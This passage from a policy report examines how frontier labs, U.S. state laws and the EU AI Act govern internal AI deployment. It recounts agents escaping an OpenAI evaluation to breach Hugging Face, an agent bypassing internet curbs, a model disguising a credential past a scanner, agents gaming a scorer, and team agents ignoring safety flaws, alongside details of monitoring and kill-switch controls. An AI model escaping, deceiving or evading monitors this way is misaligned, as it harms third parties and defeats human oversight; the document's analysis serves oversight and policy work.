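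Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover is roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He says any such number is a subjective opinion, since there is no comparable history to calculate it from. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough to let them stop later if they have to.

### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

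OpenAI slowed down twice. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also took the main research model out of use and encrypted it. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. The reasons for the pause were the incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

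Before July, OpenAI had monitored many training runs and most internal coding, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to other models that read its reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. If a company's supply of chips is fixed, that overhead alone reduces the number of copies it can run by about a sixth.

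OpenAI then replayed the July records through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

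On September 20, an agent in training got around restrictions meant to block access to the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it needed to stop. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Because its safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the internet, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

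In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. After a person or a monitoring system orders a halt, the model can produce output for that job for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request to a model also fails. The 35 seconds begin only when the halt is ordered. In September it took 18 minutes for a person to start looking at the alert, and much longer for anyone to act.

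The system also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This requirement gives OpenAI a central list of such jobs, which would help anyone trying to enforce a limit on copies. The list would not show the number of copies, though, because one job can launch thousands of agents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets out three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so it can find the weaknesses first.

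The strictest isolation ends when the model passes from research to staff use. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can then give it wider access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour. The review between the two stages therefore determines when a model gains much more authority. None of the controls OpenAI describes limits the number of copies at any stage.

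### Would fewer copies have helped?

A limit on copies would not have prevented the GitHub post, which took one agent an hour. The September breach also began with a single agent.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because the number of agents clearly mattered. METR judges that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. The agents divided the work and handed notes to successors with larger budgets. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which a lone agent cannot do. Having more agents also makes rare discoveries more likely. If each agent has a 1 in 700 chance of finding some crucial weakness, the chance that at least one finds it is 63% with 700 agents and less than 10% with 70.

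Even so, the limit of 5,000 copies considered earlier would probably not have prevented the attack. Only about 1,200 agents used the message board, and they were not all running at once. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most 6% of them used the board. At that rate, 5,000 agents would have included up to 300 participants. Even 53 agents were enough to post more than a thousand messages within three hours of the first one. OpenAI could also have complied with the limit by running the same test in batches. Messages stayed on the board after an agent had finished, so each batch could have continued the work of the last. Something close to this did happen, as many of the participants came from groups of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11.

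A limit of a few dozen copies, with the shared service wiped between batches, would have made an attack of this kind much less likely, largely because of the wiping. It would also have made the test very slow.

Authority is the better explanation, but only if it includes what agents can actually reach as well as what the company permits. OpenAI permitted the agents only to install packages and attack a designated target, not to use the internet or talk to each other. A law that merely forbade internet access for models under test would have repeated a rule OpenAI already had. The weakness was a shared service that connected thousands of supposedly separate agents and had its own route to the outside. Cutting that route, or monitoring the test, would have addressed the danger with almost any number of copies running.

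In a later experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. If every attempt were independent, that would prevent as many attempts as cutting 20,000 agents to 200. The comparison is rough because the July attempts were far from independent, since agents persuaded each other to join. It still suggests that the conditions under which copies run can matter as much as a very large cut in their number. OpenAI had deliberately left those protections off to measure the model's full abilities.

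### Nine agents and a hospital

Even groups too small to be affected by any realistic limit on copies can behave worse than individuals. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on tasks where safety conflicted with cost. The study used five Anthropic models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per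 patient.

Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a team did, with a manager dividing the job among eight coders who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

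Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy in the sepsis task was to combine a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder who could change any part of the program.

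The two goals conflict, so a team that misses more patients also saves more money. These teams therefore made a different choice rather than simply doing bad work. The experiment also compares one agent with nine, which is little evidence about how nine hundred would behave. The remedy, a safety lead, worked because one agent had wider authority than the others, but a rule that confined every copy to its own small task could have prevented it. The Hugging Face agents failed in the opposite way, by going far beyond their tasks. OpenAI's human staff came closer to the pattern in the experiment, since one team saw the message board in May and the people handling the July investigation never learned of it.

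### Rules that exempt testing

Many people would take "internal deployment" to mean employees using a model for their work. If a law used the term in that sense and exempted training and testing, it would have missed the Hugging Face attack entirely. The message boards first appeared in training, the attack took place during an evaluation, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led it. The September breach happened in training, so it would have escaped such a law too. (Whether existing state laws required OpenAI to report the July attack is also doubtful, according to Transformer.)

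The GitHub post shows how unclear the line between internal deployment and evaluation can be. OpenAI describes the model as in limited internal use and says that it paused "internal deployment" afterwards, but the incident happened during an evaluation. A rule that exempts evaluations might therefore have covered the model but not the session in which it broke out.

OpenAI's own rules differ in which activities they cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the training guidelines OpenAI published on September 29 apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. A law with a testing exemption would do the reverse, covering deployment but not testing. Control Room's requirement for a safety case covers both training and evaluations.

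A reasonable argument for exempting tests is that a company cannot know how dangerous a model is until it has tried to make it do dangerous things, sometimes with the safeguards off. A law that made this difficult could leave everyone less informed. But a test with the safeguards off is also when a model is most likely to do harm if it gets out. A narrower exemption could apply only where the company has shown in advance that the copies cannot reach anything outside the test. The company would have to show this beforehand because it may not notice an escape in time to prevent harm. In July, OpenAI did not learn that the agents had left the test until about a week after they had broken into another company's systems.

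## What American state laws and the EU AI Act require of internal use

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three cover internal use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to plan for the risks of using their own models and to send the state regular summaries of those risks. None of the three laws limits how many copies a developer runs. The European Union's AI Act addresses internal use less directly, and it is unclear whether it applies to a model that a company never releases.

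### Who the state laws cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

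All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so the laws can apply before any release. The main duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

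Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would not count as a large developer. It would not have to give the state a plan for internal use or any summaries. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have revenue well above the threshold.

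In these laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer doesn't have to publish this report for a model that stays inside the company, but separate clauses cover internal use.

### The clauses on internal use

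SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

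Every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

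The New York and Illinois laws repeat these clauses almost word for word. The table shows where the three laws differ, using the texts from AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027, but framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
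| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Schedule other than quarterly | Company may set a reasonable one | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
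| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois requires large developers to register from January 2027, and its act sets no later start date for the quarterly summaries, but they don't need a framework until 2028. For a year, they will have to send the state summaries of any assessments before it requires a plan for making them, though in practice California already requires that plan.

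Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers, which might worry more about a public lawsuit.

The laws require companies to describe their practices, but nothing in them sets a minimum bar for quality, as Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told Transformer. The summaries have to cover only the assessments a company has made, and SB 53 doesn't fix how often it must make them. A company whose framework promised one assessment a year could have little to report in the other three quarters. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since a framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

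The public doesn't see the summaries. A draft of SB 53 that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed in August still had a provision on publishing assessments of internal use. According to Transformer, companies fiercely opposed publication, and the provision was dropped during negotiations. The final law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

### "Use it extensively internally"

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how frontier AI rules treat internal use. The rules have unclear scope, rely on assessments at fixed times even though internal models keep changing, and give regulators no independent way to learn what companies are running. Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope in the state laws is the phrase "use it extensively internally", which is also the closest these laws come to a threshold of scale.

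None of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest that it could refer to how long a company uses a model, how much it uses it, how deeply it builds the model into its work, or how far it relies on the results. These readings can conflict. The hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack was extensive by volume, but it lasted only days and OpenAI did not depend on the agents' output for its daily work. A single agent that decided which training runs went ahead would add little volume, but the company would rely on it heavily.

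The missing definition has a limited effect because the phrase appears only in the clause on reviewing safeguards. The clause on managing catastrophic risk and the duty to send summaries refer simply to "internal use", so a company can't avoid them by keeping its use modest. It can, however, avoid or postpone the review by maintaining that its use is not yet extensive. OpenAI described the model behind the GitHub post as being in "limited" internal use.

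Companies can in effect define the phrase themselves, because it belongs to a list of subjects that each framework must describe. Breaking its own framework is a violation, so a company that set a precise threshold, such as a number of agent-hours, would have to follow it. A vague framework carries less risk of a fine. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex (Fortune, 2026). The allegation would have been harder to support if the commitments had been looser.

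A regulator could define "extensively." New York's new office may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, and those rules could plausibly explain the term. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, but "extensively" is not among them.

The threshold would be hard to set. If a rule treated 1,000 agent-hours a day as extensive, 40 researchers at OpenAI's August 2026 rate would reach it. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary coding help might also miss a small team of agents with dangerous authority. Even a well-chosen threshold would not cap the number of copies. A company that crossed it would have to carry out the review described in its framework, and could then run as many copies as it liked without the state's approval.

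### What the summaries can tell a regulator

Internal models can change too often for quarterly summaries, which suit products that change a few times a year. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be considerably more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to disclose. A company can also split an internal model into variants for different jobs, each of which keeps changing separately.

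Because summaries are due every three months, a company could start using a model internally just after sending one and release the model before the next was due. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

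Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write a report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, rather than on a fixed schedule. In the report, which would be close to a safety case, the developer would argue why this use is safe. In their account, danger requires three risk factors together with at least one of two threat vectors, or routes to harm. One vector is an insider, such as an employee who misuses the model.

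For each combination, the guide lists indicators that the company should report. The company can generally limit the report to its most capable or riskiest internal model, which keeps the work manageable even if the company runs dozens of variants. Most indicators about insiders would go to regulators confidentially, since publishing them could help people who would misuse them. The guide is meant to let a company satisfy the California, New York and EU rules with a single document, but no law requires a company to use the guide.

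A better report would still leave the regulator dependent on the company. California's SB 53 requires companies to submit summaries but not the test results behind them, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company's systems or demand the underlying data. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. According to Transformer, one AI science adviser at the office has the job of reading the summaries. The adviser could alert the attorney general, but Transformer notes that even the governor could not use the law to make a company change what it is doing.

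Before any reporting begins, a regulator needs to know how much computing power a company used in training to tell whether the law covers that company. Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator may be unable to demand this information until it has shown that the company is covered. New York and Illinois partly solve the problem by making large developers register. The register lists the developers but not which models they run internally or how many copies.

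*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's logic as letting companies design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. So far, California's provisions on internal use rely much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. Illinois goes further. From 2028, its auditors must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. They will check whether each company complies with its framework, including the provisions on internal use, and with the duty to send summaries. Each company must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor could find that a company skipped a review promised in its framework, but could not fail a company for promising a weak review.

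Employees are the other possible source of warnings. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no one has been hurt yet. Kwon and Casper note that New York's act has no such protection.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

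California officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher, had earlier concluded that "seemingly" none of the three state laws required a report. All three use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

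| What counts as a critical safety incident | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known deaths or injuries |
| Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no sign of harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known deaths or injuries |
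| A model using deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception clause requires no actual harm. Its exemption for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, but not deception of the company or an escape from its network. KQED likewise reported that the models were told to hack but not to escape.

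The law seems to require that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, which is harder to show. They got past the controls on internet access, but mainly by exploiting technical flaws. They also tried to deceive, but METR found that their target was the automated scorer. A lawyer could argue that fooling a company's scorer means deceiving the company, but a program that grades answers isn't obviously part of the company's "controls or monitoring".

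The case that the attack showed increased catastrophic risk is stronger, since hundreds of agents cooperated and some later took full control of an OpenAI research cluster. On balance, Snow's reading is more natural, though a cautious company could reasonably have filed a report. A much smaller incident may fit the deception clause better. The model behind the GitHub post disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner, so it used deception directly against a control. But it told its user why, and it would be hard to argue that the disguise materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

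The high bar was partly deliberate. One amendment to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A rule that applies only after injuries gives the state little warning of an escape that has not yet hurt anyone.

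A duty to report would hardly have changed when the public learned of OpenAI's role in this case, because OpenAI announced it a day after connecting its agents to the breach, well within even a 72-hour limit. A duty could have mattered more for the earlier GitHub post. OpenAI disclosed that at least ten weeks after it happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Without them, the state learns about a near miss only if the company or its victim chooses to disclose it.

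In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack well but not the GitHub post or the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal security. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these incidents triggered the existing law.

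### The EU's two tests

Two events trigger the AI Act's duties. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, whether to a customer or for the provider's "own use". Because this second definition applies to systems, it does not settle whether the Act's rules on the most dangerous capabilities, which apply to models, cover internal use.

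Here, a model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software, tools and permissions that let people or agents use it. The Act's strictest rules for systems cover listed high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, so they would seldom affect an agent that writes code for an AI company. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must assess and reduce large-scale risks. For these models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market.

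Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers even unreleased models. It relies on Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the Act. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A frontier model can do little inside a company without tools and permissions, so almost any model in everyday internal use would be part of such a system. Kwon and Casper also find this argument persuasive.

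Apollo Research also notes that under Article 2(1), the Act could apply wherever the company is based if staff in the EU use an internal system, or if people in the EU use its output, even if the copies run in America. These cases fall first under the rules for systems, so Recital 97 is still needed to apply the rules for models.

The recital also poses a problem for Apollo's argument, because it exempts a provider's own model from the duties on models when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to supplying a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are unaffected. A company could claim this exemption for a model that only helps its researchers, but the claim's success would depend on what "essential" means. Anthropic would find it difficult to call Claude inessential to its products when Claude writes most of the company's code. OpenAI could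 make a better case for a research model that it never meant to release.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service (Article 2(8)), and systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). This second exception appears at first to exempt AI research by AI, the use that causes most concern.

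Apollo reads the scientific exception narrowly. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and EU rules on chemicals reserve the scientific category for controlled, laboratory-scale work that isn't meant to develop a product. By that standard, a model built only to study how AI systems deceive people would be exempt, while thousands of agents improving a company's next commercial model would not. Apollo acknowledges that the European Commission may prefer a wider definition, which could include very large scientific projects.

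The exclusion for testing is harder to argue against. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was being evaluated, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Even on Apollo's reading, the Act would not cover a model that had never left testing. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already public. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from the attack and argues, much as Apollo does, that companies cannot assume an unreleased model is exempt.

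The case for coverage under the EU AI Act is therefore strong once a company regularly uses a model to work on its products, with a clear connection to the EU, and weak while the model is still being tested. A model whose research use gradually becomes part of the company's daily operations falls in between, and there may be no single event that marks when it was "put into service".

### What the Code of Practice adds

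The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet the Act's duties on models. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a covered model's life, including during development, but the Code doesn't extend the Act to models that would otherwise be exempt. Signatories can define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk they accept. Kwon and Casper warn that this lets a company treat its own offices as a lower-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

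The Code accounts for change better than a quarterly schedule does, because a signatory must update its detailed report on a model if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through new tools or more inference compute. More inference compute could mean letting one agent think for longer or running a thousand agents at once. Because the requirement depends on a change in capability, it applies more clearly to longer thinking than to extra copies of an unchanged model. To apply it to extra copies, a company would have to recognise that they can do something together that one cannot do alone, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

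Researchers disagree about how much a regulator would learn about internal use under the Code. Maheshwari and colleagues treat the Code, like the state laws, as requiring reports on the risks of internal use. But Kwon and Casper note that a company must submit its detailed model report only when it places a model on the market. If a model used only internally does not count as placed on the market, the regulator would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which describes its processes at a high level. The Code also requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches. Unlike the American definition of a critical safety incident, the Code covers these breaches even when no one dies or suffers bodily injury.

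### From a thousand copies to a million

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model, keeps it internal, and within a month increases the number of copies doing capabilities research from a thousand to a million. SB 53 would require the developer to follow whatever review process its own framework prescribes for extensive internal use. If it had made a new risk assessment, it would also have to send the state a summary by the next deadline, but the summary would not have to mention the number of copies. Illinois will require the same process and disclosure, and from 2028 an auditor will be able to check whether the review took place.

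New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements in the interests of safety and transparency, so it could probably ask companies to report agent-hours or inference compute without new legislation. The RAISE Act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. This prohibition covers internal use, but a company can satisfy it by filing a form and paying its share of the office's costs, and registration does not limit how many copies it may run. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, less than twice the value of the inference that the median OpenAI researcher used each day in August 2026.

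If the EU AI Act covered the model, the developer would have to manage the model's systemic risks. A developer that had signed the Code would also have to judge whether the extra copies materially changed those risks. It might decide to limit the copies as a precaution, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum.

On September 4, 2026, the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading companies to negotiate an agreement controlling the pace of AI development, with outside bodies to verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the agreement should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

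## Company safety frameworks and outside evaluators

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework's procedure for extensive internal use, so the law's strictness depends heavily on what companies write in their frameworks. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a safety policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

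### Google DeepMind's review of internal use

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews from external launches to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced abilities in AI research. It gave no number for "large-scale". Version 3.1 of its safety framework, published on April 17, 2026, instead requires the review for "high-risk internal deployments". That was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July.

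The new wording makes some sense, because one agent that can start training runs may be more dangerous than ten thousand that correct comments in code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lets reviewers consider that small, private deployments can pose much less risk than large or public ones. But its sections on the review don't explain what makes an internal deployment high-risk. They give no number of copies, amount of computing power or list of permissions, so the company has to judge case by case whether a review is needed.

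The review applies only to models that have reached certain capability levels. A model reaches the lowest level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". From then on, Google must approve any high-risk internal use in advance. It also reassesses the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Two higher levels concern AI research and also require a safety case. The first applies when use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

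That cost condition makes the number of copies matter indirectly. If a research team cost $10 million a year and agents could do its work for $30 million, the model would fall short of the threshold, however good its work was. If the cost of AI performance kept falling thirteenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, the agents would cost the same as the team in about five months.

The acceleration level has a different weakness, because a model reaches it only after speeding up research. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give earlier warning, but its main capability assessment is due before a new model's first external deployment, so a model that Google never released would have no such deadline. Google also checks for large changes in capability after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, and those checks could catch the problem sooner.

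Google's framework would probably not have required a review before a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Google requires its safeguards against dangerous hacking ability only for external deployment, since it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop employees from misusing a model. The tested model's ability to evade oversight could have triggered other safeguards, but these don't apply to "further development", a term that could easily include testing a research model. Google would still have had to protect the model's weights against theft.

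Under Google DeepMind's framework, an "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The one-paragraph governance section refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or executive. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement, though it describes the new version as an improvement overall.

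### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Companies disagree about how much acceleration should prompt them to change their behaviour and what that change should be. For each framework, the table gives the finding that would most affect internal use. The entries for OpenAI and Meta come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Company and version | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The model has made AI progress substantially faster, or can replace any capabilities research team at similar cost | Safety case and approval before high-risk internal use, and stronger security for the weights |
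| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months, or an AI agent surpasses human research scientists | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic assesses the risk and decides whether to continue |
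| Meta, February 2025 | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack | A halt to development, with access for only a few experts |

METR measured a pace at Anthropic nearly double the earlier rate, which is about enough to meet Anthropic's own threshold. Google might well call it substantial. It would fall far short of the fivefold standard at OpenAI, which had the firmest response but also the highest threshold. OpenAI's newer controls depend less on that threshold, because since November 2026 they have required a safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

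Meta's 2025 framework was the most explicit about narrowing access. At the risk level just below the one in the table, only a core research team could access the model. But the framework's thresholds covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model would not have triggered them just by doubling the speed of Meta's research.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training and deployment if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's safety controls. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment and adopted a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which lets the company decide whether to pause, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026).

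Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and these do cover unreleased models. The August 2026 report described "Model 2", which Anthropic was using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also disclosed that unmonitored agents had run without restrictions and with access to sensitive resources, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders had little other way to learn either fact.

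### The model Anthropic held back from its own staff

The closest known case of a company limiting the scale of its own use became public on November 30, 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and had limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

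The same essay describes two other delays that are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had also postponed the start of early training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* shows that the six weeks in the headlines refer to that training run, not to the model that Anthropic kept from full internal use.

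In his statement, Amodei didn't name the model, give dates or explain what he meant by "full" deployment. Anthropic might have limited the number of employees with access, the number of sessions or the systems that each session could reach. If it had restricted access to a team of fifty people, they could still have run 50,000 copies if each was allowed a thousand agents. Giving every employee access but withholding training code from the model would have limited the copies' authority, not their number.

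The case shows that a leading company can postpone wide internal use and survive commercially. Amodei describes the delays as costly, which is plausible, since employees had to do their own research without a better tool. He attributes the restriction to Anthropic's general approach rather than to a particular threshold. That makes it a weak precedent, because another company, or Anthropic itself next time, could see the same evidence and allow wide internal use.

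### What Apollo Research recommended

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test a model for scheming and put controls in place before using it internally. Companies would also write policies on which employees could use the most advanced models and for what, with tiers of access based on need and possibly on security clearance. Each company would set up two dedicated bodies to oversee internal deployment.

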